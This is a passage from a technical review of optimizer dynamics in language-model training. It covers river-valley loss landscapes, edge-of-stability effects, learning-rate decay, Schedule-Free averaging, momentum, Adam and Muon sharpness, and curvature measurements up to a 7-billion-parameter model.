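A gradient step changes the position along the river by

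−η(c′(y) + ½a′(y)x²)

where c′ and a′ are the slopes of c and a. The first term moves y downstream. In a narrowing valley, the second moves it back upstream, because at a fixed distance x from the river the hillside gets higher as the valley narrows. If x crosses the valley many times while y barely moves, we can replace x² with its average:

average change in y = −η(c′ + ½a′⟨x²⟩)

Bouncing therefore slows travel along a narrowing valley. The central flow contains the same term as a penalty on sharpness.

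When gradient noise with variance σ² causes the bouncing and ηa is small, ⟨x²⟩ is about ησ²/(2a). On average, y then moves as if it were descending

c(y) + (ησ²/4) log a(y)

*Neural Thermodynamic Laws for Large Language Model Training* calls the upstream push an entropic force, by analogy with the forces that random molecular motion produces. This force is easy to miss in a loss curve because the hillside loss stays near ησ²/4 however narrow the valley gets.

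In a valley of fixed width, doubling the learning rate η doubles the speed. If the valley narrows downstream, with curvature growing as e^(ky), and the river has a constant downstream slope g, the speed per step is η(g − ησ²k/4). This is highest at η = 2g/(σ²k). At twice that rate progress stops, and at higher rates y moves back upstream.

The push affects only movement that changes the curvature. A real network has many flat directions, so it can still make progress along those that do not narrow the valley.

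### Noise and instability

Bouncing has two causes in this model. Gradient noise produces it at any learning rate, with average

⟨x²⟩ = ησ² / (a(2 − ηa))

Instability needs no noise but only appears when a is close to 2/η.

Near the threshold, the effects of noise and instability become hard to tell apart. If a is below 2/η by a small amount δ, the formula gives ⟨x²⟩ ≈ ησ²/(2δ), so halving the distance to the threshold doubles the variance of x. The correlation between successive positions is 1 − ηa, so x moves slowly in a gentle valley, but as ηa approaches 2 it flips sides at almost every step, as it does in an unstable run.

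The valley used earlier to illustrate self-stabilization narrows, with a(y) = y and a downstream slope of 0.0005. The table gives results for this valley at η = 0.01, with noise of variance 1 added to the gradient in x.

| Curvature a | Average x² from noise | Correlation between successive positions | Speed along y, relative to no noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.00028 | 0.8 | 72% |
| 100 | 0.00010 | 0 | 90% |
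| 180 | 0.00028 | −0.8 | 72% |
| 190 | 0.00053 | −0.9 | 47% |
| 195 | 0.00103 | −0.95 | −3% |
| 199 | 0.00503 | −0.99 | −403% |

Movement along y stops where the curvature is about 194.9, which agrees with the value from Liao and colleagues' formula for this valley.

At 2/η the noise formula breaks down, because a quadratic has no steady bounce there, and only self-stabilization limits the oscillation.

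### What the model predicts for learning-rate decay

In a valley of fixed width, learning-rate decay mainly removes hillside loss. In a narrowing valley, it also lets training go further. Halving η to 0.005 in the example moves the stopping point from a curvature of 195 to about 397. This fits the rise in sharpness that Belloni and colleagues saw during the decay phase.

For a single hillside, *Neural Thermodynamic Laws* finds the same best decay as Wen and colleagues. This schedule halves the rate η, then increases 1/η by a at every step. It therefore reaches a final rate η_min in fewer than 1/(aη_min) steps. This bound doesn't depend on the rate before the decay, so a higher constant rate shouldn't need a longer decay. Halving the final rate roughly doubles the time needed, and the rate never reaches zero.

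The researchers tested these predictions by training GPT-2-small, a 124-million-parameter model, on OpenWebText. They used 2,000 steps of warmup, 7,000 at a learning rate of 0.0006 and 1,000 of cosine decay. For the higher final rates, validation loss rose linearly with the final rate η_min, as 3.145 + 110η_min, which the theoretical model predicts when the bouncing has time to settle. The loss was lowest at a final rate of about 0.00005 and increased at lower final rates. This may reflect the short cosine decay more than a general problem with ending at zero, since the best cooldown shapes of Dremov and colleagues did end at zero.

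In a separate sweep, raising the constant learning rate lowered the final loss, until the run at 0.0015 failed numerically. This also agrees with the prediction.

The researchers used the slope of 110 to roughly estimate the number of hillside directions. They treated Adam as signed gradient descent, which moves every parameter by exactly η, and assumed equal noise everywhere. This gave about 5 million directions, or 4% of the parameters, far more than the few dozen large eigenvalues in Hessian studies of image classifiers. But in this model every direction that has had time to settle adds the same loss, regardless of its curvature, so the count can include many gentle directions that would fall in the bulk of a Hessian plot.

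To look for narrowing of the valley, they compared constant learning rates of 0.0003, 0.0006 and 0.0012. Each run then moved to a final rate of 0.0006 over 3,000 steps, so that all had similar hillside loss. If bouncing does not slow travel along the river, runs with the same sum of learning rates should end with the same loss. The curves nearly coincided, with slightly lower losses at the smaller rates.

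This suggests that the valley narrows only a little, at least early in training. The small difference is weak evidence of narrowing, because a run at a smaller learning rate takes more steps to reach the same sum and so trains on more text. The effect could be larger later in training, but these runs were too short to show it.

### Averaging instead of decay

Averaging the parameters removes hillside loss too, as in the cooldown experiments of Dremov and colleagues. Schedule-Free training, which Aaron Defazio and colleagues introduced in 2024, builds an average into the optimizer. It uses a fast point, the running average of all fast points so far, and an evaluation point between the two. Each step works as follows:

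1. Set the evaluation point to (1 − β) × fast point + β × average.
2. Compute the gradient at the evaluation point and use it to move the fast point.
3. Add the new fast point to the average.

Schedule-Free AdamW uses the averaged weights as the finished model. It keeps the learning rate constant after warmup, so training can stop at any time. It uses no more memory than AdamW, whereas storing a separate average of an ordinary AdamW run requires an extra copy of the model.

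An average over the whole run might seem certain to lag far behind. *Through the River* shows that the average is also a weighted average of the evaluation points. After T steps, the weight on step t is approximately proportional to (t/T)^(C−1), with C = 1/(1 − β). A larger β therefore favours recent steps. If the evaluation point moves along the river at a constant speed, these weights give the following results after 5,000 steps:

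| β | Progress of the average, relative to the evaluation point | Equivalent number of equally weighted positions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 53% | 4,950 |
| 0.5 | 67% | 3,750 |
| 0.95 | 95% | 490 |

At β = 0.95, the average stays close behind and still combines enough positions to cancel most of the bouncing.

A lagging average does more harm when the river bends. *Through the River* uses an example with two parameters, u and v, in which the river is the curve uv = 1. The points (2, 0.5) and (4, 0.25) lie on it, but their midpoint, (3, 0.375), does not. In this example, the average left the river at β = 0.1 and 0.5 but stayed close to it at 0.9.

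The language-model experiments showed the same sensitivity. The researchers trained a 124-million-parameter LLaMA-type model on 2.5 billion tokens from the SlimPajama text dataset. From each saved checkpoint, they ran a short AdamW decay starting at a learning rate of 0.0001, so that the model would hardly move downstream. The decay sharply lowered the loss when the checkpoints came from ordinary AdamW at a constant learning rate. It barely changed the loss when they came from Schedule-Free AdamW at β = 0.95, and further averaging did not help either. At β = 0.1 and 0.5, the decay again lowered the loss sharply. A GPT-2-type model of the same size gave the same results on another dataset.

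Schedule-Free training also raises the stability threshold. Late in training, each new fast point barely changes the average, so a gradient moves the evaluation point by only about (1 − β)η times its size. The threshold for Schedule-Free gradient descent is therefore 2/((1 − β)η), which is ten times the usual 2/η when β = 0.9. In full-batch runs on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, sharpness at the evaluation point settled near this higher threshold.

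In the original method, β sets both the stability threshold and the length of the average. A modified version separates the two by making C an independent setting. With this change, the average did well even at β = 0.1 and 0.5, and C = 200 improved on the best original run. With batches of 2 million tokens, the original version did worse than AdamW with a cosine schedule, while the modified version matched it. The experiments used small models and short runs, so they don't show whether the method works as well at a larger scale.

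### AMUSE: averaging with Muon

*AMUSE* (May 2026) combines Schedule-Free averaging with Muon, an optimizer that makes the independent components of a weight matrix's update about the same size. In a 124-million-parameter Llama-type model, the 30 steepest Hessian directions contained much of the gradient but only about 1% of the length of Muon's update, so Muon moves mostly along the flat directions.

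Equalizing the components also causes bouncing. A component that always moves by η cannot settle at zero. From 0.3η it jumps to −0.7η, then back. This happens even without noise or curvature above the stability threshold.

Computing the gradient closer to the average makes its steep part smaller before Muon rescales it. Early in training, however, the average is too far behind to be a good place to compute gradients. AMUSE therefore raises β gradually after T₀ steps of warmup:

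β(t) = 1 − (T₀/t)^ρ (1 − β_init)

With the settings chosen for the smallest model (T₀ = 4,000, ρ = 0.8 and β_init = 0.6), β reaches about 0.87 at step 16,000. The exponent ρ is at most 1, because a faster rise would shorten the average as training went on. In the 124-million-parameter model, the share of the gradient's length in steep directions at the evaluation point fell from 0.79 at step 2,000 to 0.31 at step 16,000.

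The researchers trained models with 124 million, 720 million and 1.3 billion parameters on FineWeb, a collection of web text. AMUSE had lower validation perplexity than AdamW, Schedule-Free AdamW and Muon at all three sizes. For the smallest model, the final values were:

| Method | Validation perplexity |
|---|---|
| Muon, constant rate | 32.93 |
| Muon, constant rate, best averaging of saved checkpoints | 29.91 |
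| Muon, cosine schedule | 28.63 |
| AMUSE | 28.48 |

AMUSE clearly beats averaging the checkpoints of an ordinary run, so it matters where the optimizer computes its gradients. AMUSE is only slightly better than a well-tuned cosine schedule, and its main advantage is that it achieves this result without a training length fixed in advance. It takes about 2% more time per step than Muon and stores one more copy of the parameters.

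At 720 million parameters, AMUSE reached Muon's final perplexity in 1.51 times fewer steps. But the researchers took Muon's settings for this model from an earlier benchmark, whereas they searched 60 Muon configurations for the smallest model. At 1.3 billion parameters, the best learning rate for Muon was the highest of the three they tried, so a higher one might have done better. Some of AMUSE's lead in the larger models may therefore come from less thorough tuning of Muon.

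### Momentum allows a higher learning rate

Momentum also combines information from many steps, but it averages gradients rather than parameters. Lu and colleagues (September 2026) study the form

m ← βm + (1 − β)∇L(w), then w ← w − ηm

Their theorem covers full-batch training that starts on the river with m = 0. It assumes a nearly flat river that turns very slowly, under the same strict conditions as their result for plain gradient descent, and β can be at most 0.99. They prove that training then stays close to the river for learning rates up to about

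(1 + β)/(1 − β) × 2/γ_max

where γ_max is the largest curvature near the river. After a short initial phase, k steps move the parameters about as far as a flow along the river would in time ηk, whatever the value of β.

Momentum therefore speeds up travel only by permitting a higher learning rate. At β = 0.9, the highest stable learning rate is 19 times higher than without momentum. Defining momentum without the factor 1 − β changes the meaning of η but not the highest stable speed.

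The theory sets a minimum for β but no single best value. If the learning rate η is r times the limit for plain gradient descent, β has to be at least (r − 1)/(r + 1), which is 0.67 for r = 5 and 0.9 for r = 19. Above this minimum, the choice should matter little until β is so close to 1 that the river may turn within the stretch the optimizer averages over. On a two-parameter loss with a winding river, β = 0.999 failed at every learning rate.

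Lu and colleagues checked this by using SGD with momentum to train a language model with about 20 million parameters on TinyStories, a dataset of simple stories. The table gives the validation loss.

| Learning rate | β = 0 | β = 0.9 | β = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.066 | 2.065 | 2.073 |
| 1 | diverged | 1.781 | 1.783 |

This is just the predicted pattern: momentum made almost no difference at the lower rate but made the higher one usable.

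The size of the gain does not match, however. Their curve fitted to the highest usable rates rises only about 4.6-fold between β = 0 and 0.9, rather than 19-fold. For Adam, the corresponding fit rises by only about a third. Mini-batches may explain part of the shortfall. Rewritten for this definition of η, the mean-square condition of Andreyev and colleagues is

m(1 − β)/(1 + β) + v/m ≤ 2/η

where m is now the mean curvature across batches and v its variance. Momentum shrinks the first term but leaves the second alone, so beyond some point more momentum hardly raises the limit.

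Noise in the gradient also remains. For a hillside with constant curvature a, solving the momentum equations gives

⟨x²⟩ = ησ² / (a(2 − ηa(1 − β)/(1 + β)))

Momentum changes when the variance grows without limit, but for small ηa the variance is still about ησ²/(2a), so the upstream push in a narrowing valley doesn't change either. Momentum therefore helps when instability limits the learning rate, but it can't raise the learning rate at which noise stops progress along a narrowing river.

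## Adam and Muon: which curvature matters depends on the optimizer

Adam and Muon, the main optimizers for language models, rescale the update before each step. This changes which directions count as steep, so ordinary sharpness no longer shows when training will become unstable.

### Adam's rescaled landscape

For each parameter, Adam keeps a moving average m of the gradient g and a moving average ν of its square:

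m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

ν ← β₂ν + (1 − β₂)g²

w ← w − ηm/√ν

Implementations also add a tiny constant to √ν to avoid dividing by zero. At the common setting β₂ = 0.999, ν averages over roughly the last 1,000 steps.

Suppose we hold ν fixed and let the preconditioner P be the diagonal matrix with entries √ν. In the rescaled coordinates P^(1/2)w, Adam becomes gradient descent with momentum. The Hessian in these coordinates is P^(−1/2)HP^(−1/2), and its largest eigenvalue is the preconditioned sharpness.

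The earlier loss has curvature 20 along one parameter and 1 along the other. If √ν is 20 for the first parameter and 1 for the second, both preconditioned curvatures are 1, and the same learning rate suits both. But if we rotate this valley by 45 degrees, the larger preconditioned curvature is at least 20 times the smaller, whatever per-parameter step sizes we choose.

To find the stability threshold, let a be the preconditioned curvature along one direction and let x flip between 1 and −1. Then m also alternates, with size a(1 − β₁)/(1 + β₁). AdamW adds weight decay, which multiplies every parameter by 1 − ηδ at each step, where δ is the decay strength. The rest of the step must take x from 1 − ηδ to −1, so η times the size of m equals 2 − ηδ. This gives

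a = (2/η − δ)(1 + β₁)/(1 − β₁)

Without weight decay, the threshold is (2/η)(1 + β₁)/(1 − β₁), or 38/η at β₁ = 0.9. At η = 0.001, weight decay of δ = 0.1 lowers it only from 38,000 to about 37,998.

### Does the threshold hold when ν changes?

In real training, ν changes with the gradients, so this calculation is only approximate. On a one-parameter quadratic, if η is too large, RMSProp (Adam without momentum) has growing oscillations for only a limited time, because the growing gradients raise ν, which shrinks the steps.

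In *Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) therefore began with "frozen" Adam. They trained a network with five hidden tanh layers on CIFAR-10 using full-batch Adam, took ν from the middle of the run, then trained the same network from scratch with ν fixed at those values. At each learning rate, preconditioned sharpness rose to 38/η and levelled off, and raw sharpness mostly stopped rising too.

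With real Adam, preconditioned sharpness settled at the same threshold for a range of η, β₁ and β₂, even at β₂ = 0.9, where ν averages over only about ten steps. It also did so in a convolutional network and two Wide ResNets. With other adaptive optimizers, including AdamW, Adagrad and RMSProp, preconditioned sharpness in the fully connected network settled at or just above each optimizer's own threshold.

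RMSProp's preconditioned sharpness stayed slightly above the threshold, while Adam's fluctuated around it. Cohen and colleagues suggest that momentum makes an overshoot more violent. When curvature is 10% above the threshold, an oscillation grows by a factor of 1.2 per step under plain gradient descent, but by a factor of almost 1.8 with Polyak momentum of 0.9.

At extremely small learning rates, preconditioned sharpness sometimes levelled off below the threshold. When the researchers froze ν at step 6,000 of one such run, the preconditioned sharpness quickly rose to the threshold, so the changing ν had been keeping it lower. They suspect that momentum can produce large gradients even when training is stable, which keep raising ν.

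With mini-batches, the pattern resembled SGD's. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, preconditioned sharpness stayed below 38/η and was lower for smaller batches. In Transformers trained on English-to-German translation, it rose to that threshold early in a 40,000-step warmup, or just short of it with the smaller batch. It then fell as the rising learning rate lowered the threshold.

### How Adam enters sharper regions

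Under real Adam, raw sharpness can keep rising after preconditioned sharpness has levelled off. At η = 0.00005, Cohen and colleagues observed a repeating cycle. Each time preconditioned sharpness crossed the threshold, the parameters began to oscillate. The oscillation produced large gradients, which raised ν until preconditioned sharpness fell below the threshold again. Raw sharpness continued to grow because the larger ν restored stability without the parameters moving to a flatter region.

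At a higher learning rate η, raw and preconditioned sharpness fell together, as in a catapult. In a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-100 to a fixed training loss, solutions were sharper when η or β₂ was small. A small β₂ lets ν adapt faster, and a small η slows the parameters' movement, so ν may have time to adjust before the oscillation pushes the network into a flatter region. Adam found sharper solutions than momentum when both trained at the same speed, but momentum at a low learning rate could find sharper solutions than Adam at a high one.

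*A Rod Flow Model for Adam at the Edge of Stability* offers two possible reasons why Adam is a forgiving optimizer: momentum raises its stability threshold, and that threshold does not limit raw sharpness. The first reason may not apply to small batches, where momentum lowers SGD's stability threshold.

### RMSProp finds the largest stable step

In their later work on central flows, Cohen and colleagues start with a simplified optimizer, Scalar RMSProp. It has one ν for the whole network, a moving average of the squared length of the gradient, so its effective step size is η/√ν. At the edge of stability, this step size times the sharpness S averages 2, which means that

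η/√ν = 2/S

This is the largest stable step size for gradient descent at the current parameters. If S falls from 200 to 100, the effective step size doubles from 0.01 to 0.02, whatever η is. The optimizer reaches this step size without computing the Hessian, because steps that are too large cause oscillation, which raises ν.

The learning rate η still matters, because it affects the size of the oscillation. The central flow is

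dw/dt = −(2/S)[∇L + ½σ²∇S]

where σ² is the average squared oscillation and increases with η. When β₂ = 0, for example, every step has length η. The parameters then jump between η/2 and −η/2 across the valley, and σ² is about η²/4.

A higher η therefore pushes training harder toward flatter regions. This often slows progress at first, but the steps can be larger later because S is lower. Cohen and colleagues call this acceleration via regularization. They tested it on a Mamba network by removing the sharpness term from the flow and keeping the step size at 2/S. This version was slower in the long run because it passed through sharper regions, which needed smaller steps. The same mechanism may explain why the textbook learning rate of 1/S did poorly on CIFAR-10, since such steps are too small to cause the oscillation that lowers sharpness.

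In full RMSProp, each parameter has its own ν. The analysis shows that at the edge, the step sizes solve a convex optimization problem involving the Hessian. RMSProp therefore adapts to curvature, even though it computes only gradients. It also reaches the edge more easily than gradient descent, because ν falls as the gradients shrink, which raises the preconditioned sharpness even on a quadratic, whose Hessian is constant.

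Raw sharpness can keep rising even though adaptive optimizers steer toward flatter regions, because progressive sharpening can outweigh the push against sharpness in the central flow. This push weakens as the learning rate η falls, which is consistent with Adam reaching sharper solutions at low learning rates. The RMSProp flow covers only full-batch training and is somewhat less accurate than the flow for gradient descent.

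### Muon and a different measure of length

Muon treats each weight matrix as a whole. Any gradient matrix G can be written as UΣVᵀ, where the columns of U and V are perpendicular unit vectors and Σ holds the singular values, the strengths of the components. Muon replaces G with UVᵀ, the nearest semi-orthogonal matrix, which sets every nonzero singular value to 1. So a gradient with singular values 10 and 0.1 produces equal movement in both components. In practice, Muon first averages gradients with momentum, then approximates UVᵀ by repeated matrix multiplication. AdamW usually handles the parameters that are not weight matrices.

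Muon sets every singular value of its update to η, so the update's spectral norm, which is its largest singular value, is also η. To first order, this update lowers the loss by η times the sum of the gradient's singular values, the most that any update with that spectral norm can achieve. The stability limit should therefore depend on curvature per unit of spectral norm rather than per unit of ordinary length.

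Islamov, Crawshaw and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Euclidean Gradient Descent Operates at the Edge of Stability*, define such a measure for any norm. Their generalised sharpness is the maximum of

dᵀHd

over all updates d with norm 1. With ordinary length, it is the largest Hessian eigenvalue. With length measured in Adam's rescaled units, it is the preconditioned sharpness. For Muon, the norm of an update to the whole network is the largest spectral norm in any layer.

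They studied spectral gradient descent, which multiplies UVᵀ by N, the sum of the gradient's singular values over all layers. Its threshold is 2/η. Muon leaves out N, so without momentum we must divide its generalised sharpness by N before comparing it with 2/η. This ratio rises when the gradients shrink, even if the curvature stays the same.

In full-batch training of a fully connected network on CIFAR-10 and a Transformer on a small Shakespeare dataset, the generalised sharpness of spectral gradient descent rose to 2/η, then stayed slightly above it. On the full CIFAR-10 dataset, ordinary sharpness remained far below 2/η. Muon without momentum also settled near its threshold. Generalised sharpness is a maximum with no simple formula, so Islamov and colleagues estimated it with a repeated search, which can miss the true value. For the spectral norm, extra searches made little difference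 to the estimate.

As with ordinary gradient descent, a local quadratic closely followed the real loss before the edge and quickly diverged from it at the edge.

### Crossing the threshold need not mean divergence

The theory is weaker than for ordinary gradient descent. On a quadratic that curves upward in every direction, Islamov and colleagues prove convergence from any starting point when generalised sharpness is below 2/η. Above 2/η, they prove divergence only from starting points on a particular line, although their experiments suggest divergence is much more common.

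*Non-Euclidean Gradient Descent Has Many Edges of Stability* (Zaika and Shumaylov, 2026) studies smooth, strictly curved norms that do not come from an inner product. It proves that for each such norm, there is a quadratic on which gradient descent still converges from a whole region of starting points at some learning rate above the first threshold for instability. In one two-parameter example, instability begins at η = 4/3, but about a third of starting directions still converge at rates between 4/3 and 2. Muon's spectral norm is neither smooth nor strictly curved, so the theorem does not apply to it directly. The theorem does show that sharpness reaching 2/η can have different consequences under different norms.

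Islamov and colleagues also saw weights start to oscillate under spectral gradient descent before generalised sharpness reached 2/η, while the local quadratic approximation was still stable. Ordinary gradient descent has no such intermediate stage.

### Three signs of the edge come apart

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining*, studied mini-batch Muon without momentum in language models with 22 million to 1 billion parameters. They measured three things:

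- **Normalised generalised sharpness** is the greatest curvature in any direction, measured in the spectral norm and divided by N. Its reference level is 2/η.
- **Loss balance** compares the average decrease in loss due to the slope with the average increase due to curvature along the actual step.
- **Update alignment** is the cosine of the angle between successive updates. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite.

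For loss balance, let s be the effective curvature, meaning the average curvature along the steps divided by N. Let ρ be the fraction of the best possible first-order decrease that a mini-batch step achieves. The expected change in loss is then

½η²N(s − 2ρ/η)

so the loss is in balance when s = 2ρ/η. With full batches, ρ is 1.

For gradient descent on a one-dimensional quadratic with curvature a, all three signs appear together at a = 2/η: the curvature is at the stability threshold, each step leaves the loss unchanged, and each update exactly reverses the previous one.

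Under Muon, the same effective curvature can occur with very different alignments. Suppose the loss is half the squared distance between a 3 × 3 matrix and its target, and the error is diagonal. Muon then moves each diagonal entry of the error toward zero by η. The table gives two starting points from Chen and colleagues, with the errors as multiples of η.

| Errors before the step | Errors after the step | Effective curvature | Alignment with the next update |
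|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | −0.2, −0.2, −0.2 | 1.25/η | −1 |
| 0.1, 1.1, 1.2 | −0.9, 0.1, 0.2 | 1.25/η | 1/3 |

Both steps lower the loss by 0.9η². In the first case, all three components overshoot, so the next update completely reverses the step. Only one component overshoots in the second case.

### Muon in language models

The main experiments used a 130-million-parameter Llama-type model, trained on 5.2 billion tokens of web text with a WSD schedule and batches of 32 sequences. At peak learning rates of 0.02, 0.04, 0.08 and 0.12, effective curvature stayed close to the balance level, with a median 4% to 6% below it in the constant phase. Normalised generalised sharpness was much higher and later approached 2/η. Successive updates were almost perpendicular, with median cosines between −0.048 and −0.032.

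Random directions in a high-dimensional space are also nearly perpendicular, so mini-batch noise could explain these small cosines. To check, Chen and colleagues froze a small Transformer at several points in training and computed updates from independent batches. The average cosines between these updates were slightly positive, from 0.017 to 0.119. Successive updates in the constant phase of training had an average cosine of about −0.03, and more than 99% of the cosines were negative. Noise therefore explains why the updates are nearly perpendicular, but the slightly negative cosines come from the movement of the parameters.

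Larger batches make the reversal stronger. In small networks, alignment was most negative with the largest batches, although it never reached −1. Among three 1-billion-parameter models, each trained on about 40 billion tokens with batches of 128, 256 or 512 sequences, the one with the largest batches also had the most negative alignment. All three stayed near loss balance.

The researchers also changed the learning rate from 0.04 in the middle of training. The table shows the average effect of a Muon step immediately after the change.

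| Model | New rate | Effective curvature | Balance level 2ρ/η | Change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22M | 0.02 | 17.2 | 34.5 | −0.020 |
| 22M | 0.04 (unchanged) | 17.2 | 17.2 | −0.0003 |
| 22M | 0.08 | 17.0 | 8.6 | +0.152 |
| 130M | 0.02 | 15.0 | 30.2 | −0.019 |
| 130M | 0.04 (unchanged) | 14.7 | 15.1 | −0.002 |
| 130M | 0.08 | 14.2 | 7.5 | +0.133 |

Halving the learning rate made the average step lower the loss, and doubling it made the average step raise the loss. Alignment stayed negative in every case, so its sign does not show whether the loss will fall. In the larger model, effective curvature was within 10% of the new balance level after 1,000 steps. In both models, the run with the doubled rate had the lowest validation loss after the final decay. A rate that raises the loss at first can therefore end with a lower loss, as the river-valley model also predicts.

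Batch size also affects the balance. For the 22-million-parameter model, doubling the batch size from 16 to 32 raised effective curvature by 18% but the balance level by only 13%, so the average step began to increase the loss.

Loss balance is weak evidence that curvature limits training, because any long run has to come close to it. Litman showed this for gradient descent, and Chen and colleagues prove it for Muon without momentum, as long as N does not shrink too fast. In the 130-million-parameter model at a learning rate of 0.04, the slope alone would lower the loss by about 0.075 per step. If curvature did not cancel nearly all of this, the loss would reach zero within about a hundred steps. Generalised sharpness levelling off near 2/η is stronger evidence, because this argument does not require it.

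### Muon with its usual momentum

Most of these results are for Muon without its usual momentum. Chen and colleagues ran one 130-million-parameter model with momentum of 0.95. Effective curvature again stayed near the balance level, but successive updates now pointed in similar directions, with a median cosine of 0.71, as expected when successive momentum averages share most of their gradients. They did not report generalised sharpness for this run, so we can't tell from it whether momentum moves the plateau.

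Čović, Lipshitz and colleagues (2026), in *Muon Operates Beyond the Edge of Stability*, tested full-batch Muon with momentum of 0.9 on a small CIFAR-10 subset. They treated Muon's rescaling as a preconditioner and measured the preconditioned sharpness. It rose well above the expected threshold of 3.8/η, yet training did not diverge.

Muon may still have a stability limit that preconditioned sharpness does not capture. The calculation of the preconditioned threshold assumes that the preconditioner changes slowly. Adam's ν averages over many steps, but Muon recomputes its rescaling at every step. Islamov and colleagues found that the threshold also fails for RMSProp when β₂ is small and ν changes quickly. Čović and colleagues instead suspect that Muon's updates are poorly aligned with the steepest preconditioned directions, but did not test this.

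A direct test would measure generalised sharpness in the spectral norm while varying Muon's momentum, first with full batches and then with mini-batches. No formula yet predicts the level at which this sharpness should settle. The language-model runs also used AdamW for some parameters, and most settings had only one random seed. Measurements for AdamW alone exist in much larger language models.

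## Language-model pretraining: measurements from 43 million to 7 billion parameters

Researchers have now measured curvature in language models with up to several billion parameters trained with AdamW. At that size they mostly use substitutes for the top Hessian eigenvalue, which can change for reasons other than sharpness.

### Why sharpness is hard to measure at scale

Finding the top eigenvalue can take hundreds of Hessian-vector products, and the calculation sometimes fails to converge. The usual way to compute each product is to differentiate the gradient. Cai and colleagues count about nine matrix multiplications per linear layer for this, compared with three for a gradient. Flash Attention and similar fast routines, which most language models rely on, typically don't implement second derivatives.

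Memory is another obstacle. According to *HessFormer* (2025), one Hessian-vector product for a model of 10 to 100 billion parameters needs more memory than a single GPU has, and the software that normally splits a model across several GPUs blocks the second differentiation it requires. The HessFormer package splits the computation across the GPUs of one machine, and its developers used it to estimate hundreds of the largest eigenvalues of a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model.

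Granziol and Juarev avoid the second differentiation by subtracting two gradients. On eight GPUs, one Hessian-vector product for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model took them about 22 seconds, compared with 90 seconds for HessFormer. Direct measurement is therefore possible for a finished model, but a hundred products would take about 37 minutes, a long time to interrupt a training run. The subtraction also loses accuracy in bfloat16, the 16-bit number format common in training. They report typical errors of order 10⁻² in bfloat16, against 10⁻⁵ in 32-bit arithmetic.

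### Critical sharpness

Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, measure curvature without second derivatives. If the optimizer's next step moves the parameters from w to w − ηΔ, the critical learning rate η_c is the smallest η at which that step would raise the loss. Their measure, critical sharpness, is 2/η_c.

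The search for η_c starts from a guessed learning rate and doubles or halves it until the loss after the step crosses its current value. This places η_c between some rate and twice that rate. Four rounds of bisection then narrow the range to about 6%. Each trial needs only a forward pass, which computes the loss without a gradient. One or two doublings are usually enough when the search starts from the previous estimate, so a measurement takes five or six forward passes.

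On a quadratic loss with gradient g, the step changes the loss by −ηΔᵀg + ½η²ΔᵀHΔ. Setting this to zero gives a critical sharpness of ΔᵀHΔ/Δᵀg. For plain gradient descent, where Δ = g, this is a weighted average of the Hessian eigenvalues λᵢ:

Σ cᵢ²λᵢ / Σ cᵢ²

Here cᵢ is the component of the gradient along the i-th eigenvector. The average equals the sharpness only if the gradient points entirely along the direction of highest curvature, and is lower otherwise.

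The critical sharpness depends strongly on how much of the gradient lies along the steepest direction. Suppose the sharpness is 200 and every other direction has curvature 1. If 10% of the gradient's squared length lies along the steepest direction, the critical sharpness is 20.9. If that share rises to 90% with the same Hessian, the critical sharpness becomes 180.1.

Something similar seems to happen on CIFAR-10. Kalra and colleagues trained a four-layer network at η = 0.03, so the threshold 2/η was about 67. With full batches, sharpness rose gradually to the threshold, while critical sharpness barely changed at first and then jumped. The jump probably comes from the gradient changing direction, since Song and colleagues had seen the gradient turn into the dominant subspace just as sharpness reached 2/η. With smaller batches, both measures rose gradually from the start, perhaps because noise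 aligns the gradient with the steep directions early in training.

### A model small enough to check

Kalra and colleagues then trained GPT-style models with about 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of educational web text. They used AdamW with a WSD schedule and tried three peak learning rates. At this size they could also measure preconditioned sharpness. It fell during warmup, stayed at AdamW's threshold during the constant phase and rose again as the learning rate decayed. Critical sharpness followed the same pattern, except that it fluctuated below the threshold during the constant phase.

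They attribute this gap to the flatter directions included in the weighted average. Momentum should widen it. At Adam's threshold, the parameters alternate between two points with equal loss on opposite sides of the valley, so along each step the loss first falls and then returns to its starting value exactly at the learning rate in use, η. The critical learning rate is therefore η and the critical sharpness is 2/η, while at β₁ = 0.9 the preconditioned sharpness is 38/η.

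With momentum, critical sharpness can track changes in curvature without being directly comparable to Adam's threshold. A value near 2/η indicates only loss balance, which any long run approaches.

### OLMo-2 7B

The largest model measured was OLMo-2 7B, an open model with public checkpoints. It was pretrained on 4 trillion tokens of web text, then trained on 50 billion tokens of more selective data in a stage called mid-training. About half of the mid-training data came from the original web collection. Critical sharpness fell quickly early in pretraining, then rose for the rest of pretraining and throughout mid-training.

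The learning rate fell for nearly all of this time. After 2,000 steps of warmup, it followed a cosine schedule that would have brought it to a tenth of its peak at 5 trillion tokens, but pretraining stopped at 4 trillion, when the rate was about 19% of its peak. The stability threshold had by then risen more than fivefold. In mid-training, the rate fell linearly to zero, which raises the threshold without limit.

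Kalra and colleagues expected sharpness to rise for this reason, and they describe the result as the first evidence of progressive sharpening at this scale. That seems fair, although a gradual change in the gradient's alignment could account for part of the rise. The result does not show that the model was at the edge of stability, because sharpness can rise along with the threshold while staying well below it.

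The measurements could not have settled that question anyway. Kalra and colleagues used batches of about 65,000 tokens, 60 times smaller than in the original training, and they acknowledge that this changes the threshold. They did not have Adam's stored averages, so they rebuilt them over 100 steps with the parameters held fixed. They also used different text for the two stages, which makes the levels before and after the switch hard to compare.

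### Models with a long constant phase

A cosine schedule makes it hard to separate the effect of the falling learning rate from that of longer training, but WSD runs make this easier. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, estimated sharpness for checkpoints of five language models by adding a little Gaussian noise to every parameter and measuring how far the next-token probabilities shifted. For small noise with variance σ², their measure of the shift is approximately σ²/2 times the sum of the Gauss-Newton eigenvalues, so it reflects total curvature more than curvature in the sharpest direction. But in a 14-million-parameter model, it closely followed the true sharpness.

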